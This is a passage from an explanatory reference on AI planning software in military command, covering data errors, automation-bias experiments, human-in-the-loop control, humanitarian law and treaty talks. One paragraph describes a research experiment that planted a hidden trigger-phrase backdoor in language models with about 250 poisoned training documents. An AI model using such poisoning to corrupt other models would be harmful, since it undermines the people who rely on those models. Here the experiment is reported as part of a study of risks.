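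An opponent may also corrupt the data itself. Someone who gained access to the bridge database could mark a damaged bridge as open or a sound one as closed. Marking a sound bridge as closed is less obviously dangerous, but it could push an evacuation onto a slower or more exposed route. Every tool that reads the database would receive the same false record, so sharing one database makes headquarters more efficient but also makes the database a more valuable target.

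Corrupted training material can be harder to find because it may affect a model only in particular circumstances. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden behaviour in language models by adding about 250 documents to their training data. Models of very different sizes needed nearly the same number, even though the larger ones were trained on more clean data. The hidden behaviour was simple: the models produced gibberish after a certain phrase. The experiment does not show that anyone has corrupted a military planning tool, or that more complicated behaviour would be easy to plant.

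### When shared data prevents more errors than it spreads

Ordinary copying mistakes cause much of the harm in a headquarters, and shared data and automatic checks can remove them. If staff retype a bridge record five times as it passes between offices, with a 1% chance of a mistake each time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 4.9%. Letting every office read the same record directly removes that source of error.

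The people who copied the record may also have noticed errors in it. Suppose 2% of the original records are wrong, and each of the five people has a 20% chance of catching such an error. About 0.66% of the records would then still contain an original error. Adding the copying mistakes brings the error rate of the manual process to about 5.5%, well above the 2% for the shared database.

If careful staff make a copying mistake only 0.1% of the time, the manual total falls to about 1.2%, which is lower than the shared database's figure. With these figures, the two processes are equal when the copying error rate is about 0.27%. An automatic check that caught half of the original mistakes would reduce the shared database's figure to 1%, making it better than the manual process again.

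These totals do not measure how far each mistake spreads. A copying mistake usually misleads the offices that receive that copy, while a mistake in a shared record misleads everyone at once. Correcting a shared record also fixes it for every office, but an officer who corrects a spreadsheet has to find everyone who still has the old one.

Kunduz is a strong argument for automatic checks. Headquarters had the hospital's location and received matching coordinates before the attack. A simple program without AI could have compared them in well under a second, though somebody would still have had to see the alert and reach the crew in time.

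The reported facts of Minab support both sides. A better-connected system might have delivered the analyst's 2019 note to the people preparing targets. But because the main database was wrong, tools and reviewers that relied on it could pass the same mistake along quickly. An unnamed person quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these had already caught some anomalies. The article gives no figure for how many mistakes the new functions miss.

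Shared data should therefore prevent more errors than it spreads when facts change often, many offices need them and somebody reliably updates the source, as with fuel stocks and aircraft availability. Common-cause error is a greater danger when records are old, an opponent can influence them, or nobody has recently looked at the places they describe. A list of buildings drawn up years before a war and not checked since is one example. For such records, a headquarters gains more by getting a fresh image or sending a scout than by running another program on the same database, and it can use some of the time that software saves to do this.

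## Whether reviewers catch bad advice

Human review, which defenders of planning software often cite as a safeguard, protects a force only if the reviewer rejects bad advice and accepts good advice. Experiments have measured both, though mostly on tasks much simpler than judging a plan.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
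|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table leaves out a form of automation bias in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Researchers call this an error of omission, and they call following wrong advice an error of commission.

Reliance on a tool can be justified even if the tool is sometimes wrong. Suppose a reviewer and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge is open, and make independent errors. If the tool is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability p, then when they disagree the chance that the tool is right is

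a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)].

When the two disagree, the tool is more likely to be right whenever a is greater than p, so the reviewer should defer to it only if it is usually more accurate than they are. A reviewer who is right 77% of the time should defer to a tool that is right 90% of the time, because the tool will be right in 73% of their disagreements. If the tool is right only half the time, the reviewer should ignore it, because it will be right in only 23% of their disagreements.

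### Iran Air Flight 655

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET brief, says the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

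Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The CSET brief says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The remedy depends on which happened, because operators who distrust a display need evidence that it is reliable, while those who misread it need a clearer display.

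The Patriot battery crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake. In some of those incidents, Patriot was set to require human approval for each engagement, and a person approved firing at a misidentified target. Army guidance favoured automatic operation, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. The Navy put more weight on human judgement, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working properly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can push operators towards either error.

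### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged five aircraft and then five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

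The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which used the same task.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
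| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's summary tables give the overall rate of changed answers as 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain why these differ from the figures above. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Cadets responded strongly to what they were told about the adviser's testing and hardly at all to whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

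The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people accepted bad advice. They appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice, so they are better estimates of the risk.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The paper reports 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that cadets refused it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which cadets had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

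Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were about equally averse to algorithms, but acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in a first answer. A rough calculation suggests that the groups did differ. If exactly half the AI advice was right, it led cadets to make about 29 changes for the better and 20 for the worse, and the public to make about 78 for the better and 143 for the worse.

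### Whether military training explains the result

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps cadets trust AI appropriately, but they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have nothing to check advice against. The advice was right only half the time, so they also lost little by taking it, but a cadet who was right 77% of the time would usually have been wrong to switch.

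The groups still differed after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds with two possible answers each measure skill poorly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became familiar. The public was more likely to agree than disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while the cadets were more likely to disagree, by 7 points. The cadets' doubts could come from their training or from three more years of seeing AI make mistakes. More of the cadets were men, and more had studied science or engineering. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Testing American students from other universities in the same year would show the effect of attending West Point more clearly.

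The cadets' response to claims of testing is a good habit if the claims are true. In this experiment the claims did not indicate accuracy, because the adviser described as "extensively" tested was wrong as often as the other one. A headquarters that trains officers to look for evidence of testing also has to make sure the evidence is real.

The original survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), supports the explanation based on skill. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Knowledge of AI had a less regular effect. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make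 officers rely on AI more. But the survey counted every change of answer, including changes for the better, so these figures measure reliance on AI rather than error.

### When people cannot check the answer

People followed bad advice far more often in a task where they couldn't look at the evidence again. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

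The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8% and 41.3%, down from 72.1% and 65.0% for their first answers overall. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference, since participants reversed 65.1% of the judgements that even a plain machine answering in a text box disagreed with.

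These rates cover only disagreements, while the West Point rates cover all wrong advice. But even if only half of the wrong advice contradicted the public's first answers, they would have followed that half about 36% of the time, well below Holbrook's figures. The most plausible reason for the gap is that people in the aircraft task could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory. People who reversed their judgement were less confident in it initially. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedure.

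In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a choice with no agreed right answer. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 cadets moved towards it. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence.

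Few cadets said they were simply obeying. Most gave moral reasons, and about two-thirds of them ended with their original answer. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, and the two recommendations always came in the same order. Still, the experiment shows how much a reviewer's answer can depend on which argument came last.

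### Why a plan is harder to review than a label

A non-exhaustive search for this reference found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which officers reviewed complete machine-made plans that contained known errors. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and a language model separately on the same ten questions about doctrine. They have planned, but not yet run, a stage in which analysts work with the model's help. Conclusions about plan review must therefore be extrapolated from simpler tasks, and most of the differences between those tasks and plan review suggest that plans are harder to review.

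Reviewers can prove that a plan breaks a fuel limit, but they often can't prove that the enemy will react differently than the plan assumes or that a better plan exists. A cadet can identify an aircraft by comparing its wing tip with a picture, but reviewers have no such reference for the right way to evacuate a town. They also get little feedback, because nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have turned out.

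A plan may also depend on assumptions that it doesn't state. A timetable for the river crossing, for example, might work only if families board in five minutes, without saying so. Using an infrared sensor in cloudy weather in DASH 2 was a fault of this kind. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, so its encouraging result doesn't show whether reviewers notice missing content, the most common fault in the MA-Bench tests of language models.

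Anchoring makes the first option unusually influential. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. David Jansson and Steven Smith found a similar effect in design work in 1991. Designers who saw a flawed example tended to copy its features, including some that their instructions ruled out. If the first plan on the screen uses the ferry landing, a staff may argue about departure times and never consider the ford. According to War on the Rocks, reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one.

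Errors may also become harder to notice as they become rarer. Advice in the West Point and Holbrook experiments was wrong about half the time, which would make a real tool useless. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a 2005 study of visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

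A more accurate tool can be safer overall even if reviewers become complacent. Suppose one tool produces 20 bad plans in every 100 and reviewers catch 80% of them, so four get through. A more accurate tool produces five bad plans in every 100, and complacent reviewers catch only half, so two or three get through. The more accurate tool would be more dangerous only if reviewers caught fewer than 20% of its bad plans.

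Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions lose concentration and eventually the ability to supervise it. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 offers some support. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic. Some analysts worried that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also blame a flood of confusing alerts. A planning staff could plausibly lose its skills in the same way, but the crash cannot show how quickly.

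### What might help

**Planning before seeing the machine's option** should reduce anchoring, because the staff first considers the problem without the software's framing. But Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first and still reversed most of those the robot disagreed with. Those were one-word answers from memory, which give a person little to defend. A rough plan with reasons would give the staff something to compare with the machine's plan, although no study described here has tested this. In a meal-planning experiment that Holbrook and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with designs that made people think before accepting advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so a hurried staff might skip this step unless the commander insists on it.

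**Showing assumptions.** A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs encourage people to verify outputs independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Planning software should therefore list facts an officer can check, such as "bridge open, last inspected in March", rather than a paragraph defending its choice. The list would omit any assumptions the software did not identify, so a reviewer would still have to look for those.

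**Seeded errors.** A headquarters can plant known errors in practice plans and count how many the staff finds. Airport software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage. The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the staff finds 12 of 20 planted errors and six real ones, it has caught 60% of the planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to find, there were about ten of them, and about four remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The estimate of remaining errors will also be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The method suits exercises better than live operations, where somebody might forget to remove a planted error.

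**Rival plans.** Tossell's cadets changed their answers when they heard the opposing argument, and Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. For the river crossing, the software could show the fastest plan beside the one with the least risk to the helicopter crew. But the study did not test showing options side by side, and two plans from the same model tend to share errors. A separate team with its own sources would avoid more of these shared errors but take longer.

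**Practice without the tool.** Planning by hand should preserve skill, but turning the software off may not remove its influence. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after they stopped using it, and the errors did not fade as they continued without help. Staffs therefore need feedback from experienced planners as well as time away from the software, and new officers should probably learn to plan by hand first. A headquarters could check for lost skill by giving staffs a similar problem each year without the tool and recording how long they take and how many serious faults their plans contain.

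## What human control of a machine-made plan requires

An officer's control over a machine-made plan depends on whether she has the time and information to check it and the freedom to reject it. Military officials usually defend planning software by promising that a person will approve its plans. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But an officer who has ten seconds to approve a plan she can't check is also in the loop, even though she has little control over the plan.

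### Four terms for human control

A person is in the loop if nothing happens until that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts and the person can stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. Suppose the software at the river assigns the scouting to the helicopter while the commander is busy on the radio. The helicopter stays on the ground if the commander is in the loop, but takes off if the commander is on the loop.

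An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. People can also use both terms for planning software. Neither term specifies how much the person must know or how much time they must have.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. American diplomats told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. A ship's defence against incoming missiles can't wait for the discussion that should come before a strike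 on a building. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the phrase among the ambiguities the Pentagon failed to clear up when it revised the directive. Both points have merit, since a flexible standard can fit many weapons but makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken it.

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018 with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. For example, if a commander uses a drone as a scout to keep a crew away from gunfire, tracking requires the plan to change when the gunfire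 moves. An officer who approves the plan without understanding how the planning tool weighs danger is in the loop but fails the tracing condition.

| Term | What it requires | Does it reach planning software? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves before anything happens | Yes, as a description |
| Human on the loop | A person can stop the system after it acts | Yes, as a description |
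| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Designers leave room for commanders and operators to judge the use of force | No; Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems |
| Meaningful human control | No agreed definition | Campaigners apply it to weapons; the philosophers' version fits any automated system |

### Where Directive 3000.09 stops

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" or to unarmed vehicles and aircraft. It therefore does not cover the relay drone at the river or the software that gave the drone its task.

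The boundary is less clear for software that proposes targets. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons need no such review. If a program picks a target and an officer clicks "approve", the Pentagon can say that the operator selected it, and the weapon then avoids the senior review even if the officer had no time to look at the target. A lawyer could reply that the Pentagon's own dictionary counts "all related equipment" as part of a weapon system, which might cover software that sends orders straight to a gun. The exclusion and the dictionary support different conclusions, and the directive doesn't mention planning tools by name.

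Other American rules do reach planning software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, from February 2020, apply to its "AI capabilities" in general. Under these principles, personnel should use appropriate judgment and care, and developers should provide methods that people can audit and systems that people can switch off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also covers all AI in national security. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A headquarters could meet this definition with a person on the loop who never approves anything in advance.

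President Trump signed that memorandum on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so, and the wording given here is from the 2023 text. The Senate Armed Services Committee has finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might extend the phrase to some planning tools.

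American targeting doctrine is moving away from human approval in advance. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision that describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Bloomberg, whose reporters read the document, it also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines without supplying them. The official's promise that a human will always be in the loop may be accurate about 2026, but the doctrine describes what the Pentagon expects later.

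### "A person approves the plan, so a person decides"

The commander who signs an order has authority over it and is responsible for it, whether a person or a machine drafted it. Those who argue that this approval ensures human control usually also claim that the commander's judgment shapes what happens. That is true only if the commander has time to review the plan, can detect its faults, has real alternatives and can refuse it without penalty. All four conditions must hold at once, because unlimited time won't help a commander who expects punishment for refusing.

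**Time.** Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, repeats the DASH 2 figure of 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. One person reading them all in that hour would have

3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 = 0.6 seconds

for each, about enough to read two words. Reading only the three highest-ranked solutions for each problem leaves 60 plans and a minute for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer has time for 30 plans, or one and a half per problem. The premise about time can therefore hold only if people leave almost all of the output unread.

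The number of approvals may also grow. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the number of options would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. An officer who supervises four at once has a quarter as much attention for each.

**Detecting faults.** Experiments on automation bias show that reviewers do much better when they can check advice against evidence, but some faults in a plan leave no evidence on the screen. If half of a tool's faults are visible there and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer catches 40% of all faults. A longer review could never raise that above 50%, but better information would raise the limit. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have data sources that relevant people can audit, and screens that show which actions the operator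 must take and which the system will perform. A planning tool could do the same by showing the date of every bridge inspection and marking which orders it will send automatically.

A commander needs plans that differ in substance. Three hundred options for one problem may all be versions of the same idea. The commander also needs to be able to reject them all. If the headquarters has replaced its planners with software, a commander who rejects the software's plans will be left without one.

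Alternatives can also become less practical while the commander is deciding. If the software tells the refuelling crew and the bus drivers to prepare for its first choice before anyone approves it, the second choice might take an hour longer than it would have when the software ranked the two. A headquarters can avoid this by holding back preparatory orders, or by showing the commander how much delay switching would cause.

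**Refusing without penalty.** Let q be the chance that a plan contains a serious fault, L the harm if the reviewer approves a faulty plan, and D the harm if the reviewer rejects a sound one. Rejecting the plan does less expected harm when

q × L > (1 − q) × D, or q > D ÷ (D + L).

If a faulty plan would cause 100 units of harm and a needless delay would cause 5, the reviewer should reject any plan with more than about a 4.8% chance of a serious fault. Suppose she also expects a reprimand for needless delay, which matters as much to her as another 45 units of harm. She will then reject a plan only when the chance of a serious fault is above 33%. If she thinks the chance is between those two figures, she will keep her doubts to herself, even though the force would want to hear them.

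A penalty for refusal can be as mild as extra paperwork. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to speed up its approval of equipment for defending against drones. Officials who reject a commander's request must attach a signed explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If approvals don't require a similar explanation, officials have a reason to approve. Hegseth's reason for urgency is serious, since delay can leave troops without a defence. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo doesn't cover plans, but a headquarters that copied the rule for machine-made plans could keep it even-handed by requiring a written reason for approvals as well as refusals.

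### The reply from ordinary staff work

Commanders have never checked every staff calculation. A general choosing between two plans doesn't recalculate the fuel and never sees most of the ideas the staff considered, just as a driver doesn't inspect every route that a navigation app rejected. On this view, the figure of 0.6 seconds is irrelevant because a commander needs to judge only the few options that matter.

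This reply is right about how headquarters work, but it holds only under several conditions. One is that somebody other than the commander has checked the figures. In an ordinary staff, the fuel estimate comes from an officer who can answer questions about it and may speak up when a plan assumes more fuel than the estimate supports. If software replaces that officer, the headquarters needs another check, such as a separate program that recalculates the fuel from its own data.

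The commander also needs options that are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. If each plan has a 30% chance of being unworkable, as with one DASH 2 tool, the chance that all three top plans are unworkable is 2.7% if their failures are independent and 30% if a single fault makes them all unworkable, and the commander can't tell which is the case by looking at the list.

Somebody also has to decide which options and details matter. A commander usually knows the habits of an experienced chief of staff who leaves something out of a briefing, but ranking software leaves things out according to its formula. If the formula gives no weight to the five minutes when the relay drone is changing its battery, the briefing will leave out the fact that the two banks will lose contact.

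Staff can partly make up for the unread output by checking a few plans at random. This works well for discovering that a tool is unreliable, but poorly for finding a rare fault in a good one. If 30% of the plans are bad, five checks have an 83% chance of finding at least one bad plan. If 1% are bad, the chance is about 5%.

### What the law asks of planners

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on people who plan attacks as well as on those who order them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but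 accepts many of its rules as customary law.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Faster software can therefore increase what the law requires. If a tool cuts six hours from planning, staff who once had no time to obtain a recent photograph may now have time to get one. A commander could still have a good reason to act at once, such as a target that is about to move. But lack of time is a weaker excuse if the headquarters chose the pace. One legal question about the strike on the school at Minab is whether planners did everything feasible if they relied on an old record and nobody compared it with recent images.

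Article 57 also says that when several targets would give a similar military advantage, planners must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Software that generates hundreds of options could find a safer one that a tired staff would miss. But it could also rank that option low if it scores plans only on time and losses to friendly forces.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how likely a weapon is to collapse it. Deciding whether the harm is excessive also requires weighing it against the military advantage, and the law sets no ratio between the two. A developer who puts a fixed weight on civilian deaths in an objective function has chosen a ratio, and the software applies it whether the advantage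 is minor or decisive unless somebody programs it to distinguish them.

The rule of proportionality applies only to attacks, so it doesn't cover the river evacuation. But Article 57 still requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during all military operations. A planner who sends buses full of evacuees past an ammunition dump to save ten minutes could breach this duty.

### Who answers for a bad plan

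Criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended, so an officer who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, but one who makes an honest and reasonable mistake usually doesn't. Courts judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who relied on planning software would have to explain why that was reasonable, which would depend on the tool's record, the officer's training and any warning signs.

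Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. The usual test is whether they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because a program can't commit a crime, the doctrine fits software badly, but it still applies to the people who use the program. A commander who learns that a section approves every target without checking it, and does nothing, may be responsible if members of that section then commit war crimes.

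If a harmful plan results from many small mistakes, a court may be unable to convict any individual. Critics call this a responsibility gap. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no one is convicted, but that gives planners less reason to be careful than the prospect of being tried themselves.

Allies share much of this law but apply it through different policies. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's online professional journal. The British wording is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets. Two officers in a coalition headquarters could therefore disagree about how closely their governments expect them to check the same machine-made target list. The article includes draft procedures that units could adapt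 while they wait for formal doctrine.

### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention software. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A narrow reading of the legal review requirement covers only things that cause harm and the systems that control them. Planning software would then count as equipment, like a map or a radio. This reading is practical, because a rule covering everything that influences an attack would require legal review even of spreadsheets. Hegseth's counter-drone memo follows the same logic. It says that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need,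 and it exempts equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive review.

The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for a wider reading, under which some decision-support systems need a review because they shape how armed forces fight. The term "method of warfare" supports her reading because it covers how a force uses its weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A tool that ranks targets and matches weapons to them could change an army's method of attack more than a new shell would.

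The most workable way to divide planning software is by whether its output directly affects who comes under attack. Software that recommends a building as a target, chooses a bomb and drafts the order has that effect, while software that assigns a relay drone to a hill does not. A review of targeting software would have to consider how the headquarters uses it, because the same ranked list is much less dangerous when staff spend an hour checking it than when they spend a minute. The review would also need repeating after a major update.

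### The Red Cross and its critics

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, accepts that AI decision support can help commanders obey the law. In a 2024 report on contemporary armed conflicts, it recognised that such tools can bring together information about civilians that planners would otherwise miss. It holds that people must still make the legal judgments, with software only supporting them. The ICRC is stricter about autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty that bans those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

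Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, specialists in military law, argued in 2013 that the law doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. They considered autonomous weapons lawful if the weapons can distinguish civilians from fighters and people use them in suitable conditions. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued the same year that states should develop standards gradually under existing law, because a ban would be unenforceable and might prevent technology that reduces civilian harm. These arguments about weapons extend easily to planning tools. If the law allows a weapon to act without approval of each attack, it is hard to see why it would forbid a program to draft a plan.

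The ICRC reads "those who plan or decide" to mean that people must form the judgment about an attack, while Schmitt and Thurnher's approach allows people to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and how to use a system. For planning software, the dispute would be about how much a commander can settle in advance. A person can decide in the morning that no bus route may pass within two kilometres of the fighting, and software can apply that rule all day. But whether the deaths of ten civilians would be excessive depends on facts that may not exist until minutes before the attack.

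The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in 2021 that people who work inside fast automated systems come to see the situation in the system's terms, which makes meaningful control very hard to achieve. If she is right, requiring a person to make the legal judgment may protect civilians much less than the ICRC hopes. Her argument is a reason to change how people work with the software, and perhaps to keep it out of some decisions, but it doesn't show that people judge well without it.

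### International talks by December 2026

The most advanced international talks cover autonomous weapons and leave out planning software. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

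Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. It says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both views have some merit. Governments had spent more than ten years on discussions before agreeing to draft anything, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

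The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favor. The Assembly's resolutions put pressure on governments but generally don't bind them. A separate effort covers planning software. In December 2024 the Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

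The Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits have the widest scope, since they cover decision support as well as weapons. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these forums is negotiating a treaty specifically on planning software, although existing humanitarian law applies when armed forces use it.

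### How far to let software into command

Supporters of rapid adoption want to put the tools in headquarters now and keep a person's approval as the final step. In his June memorandum, Trump tells security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", although he also orders testing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend deploying decision-support tools in command centres during real operations, so that users learn the tools' limits and engineers get feedback. Waiting is also dangerous, because people already die because of stale target lists and slow warnings, and an opponent may not wait. But this policy relies heavily on human approval, which rapid adoption weakens if it brings more plans, shorter deadlines and fewer experienced planners.

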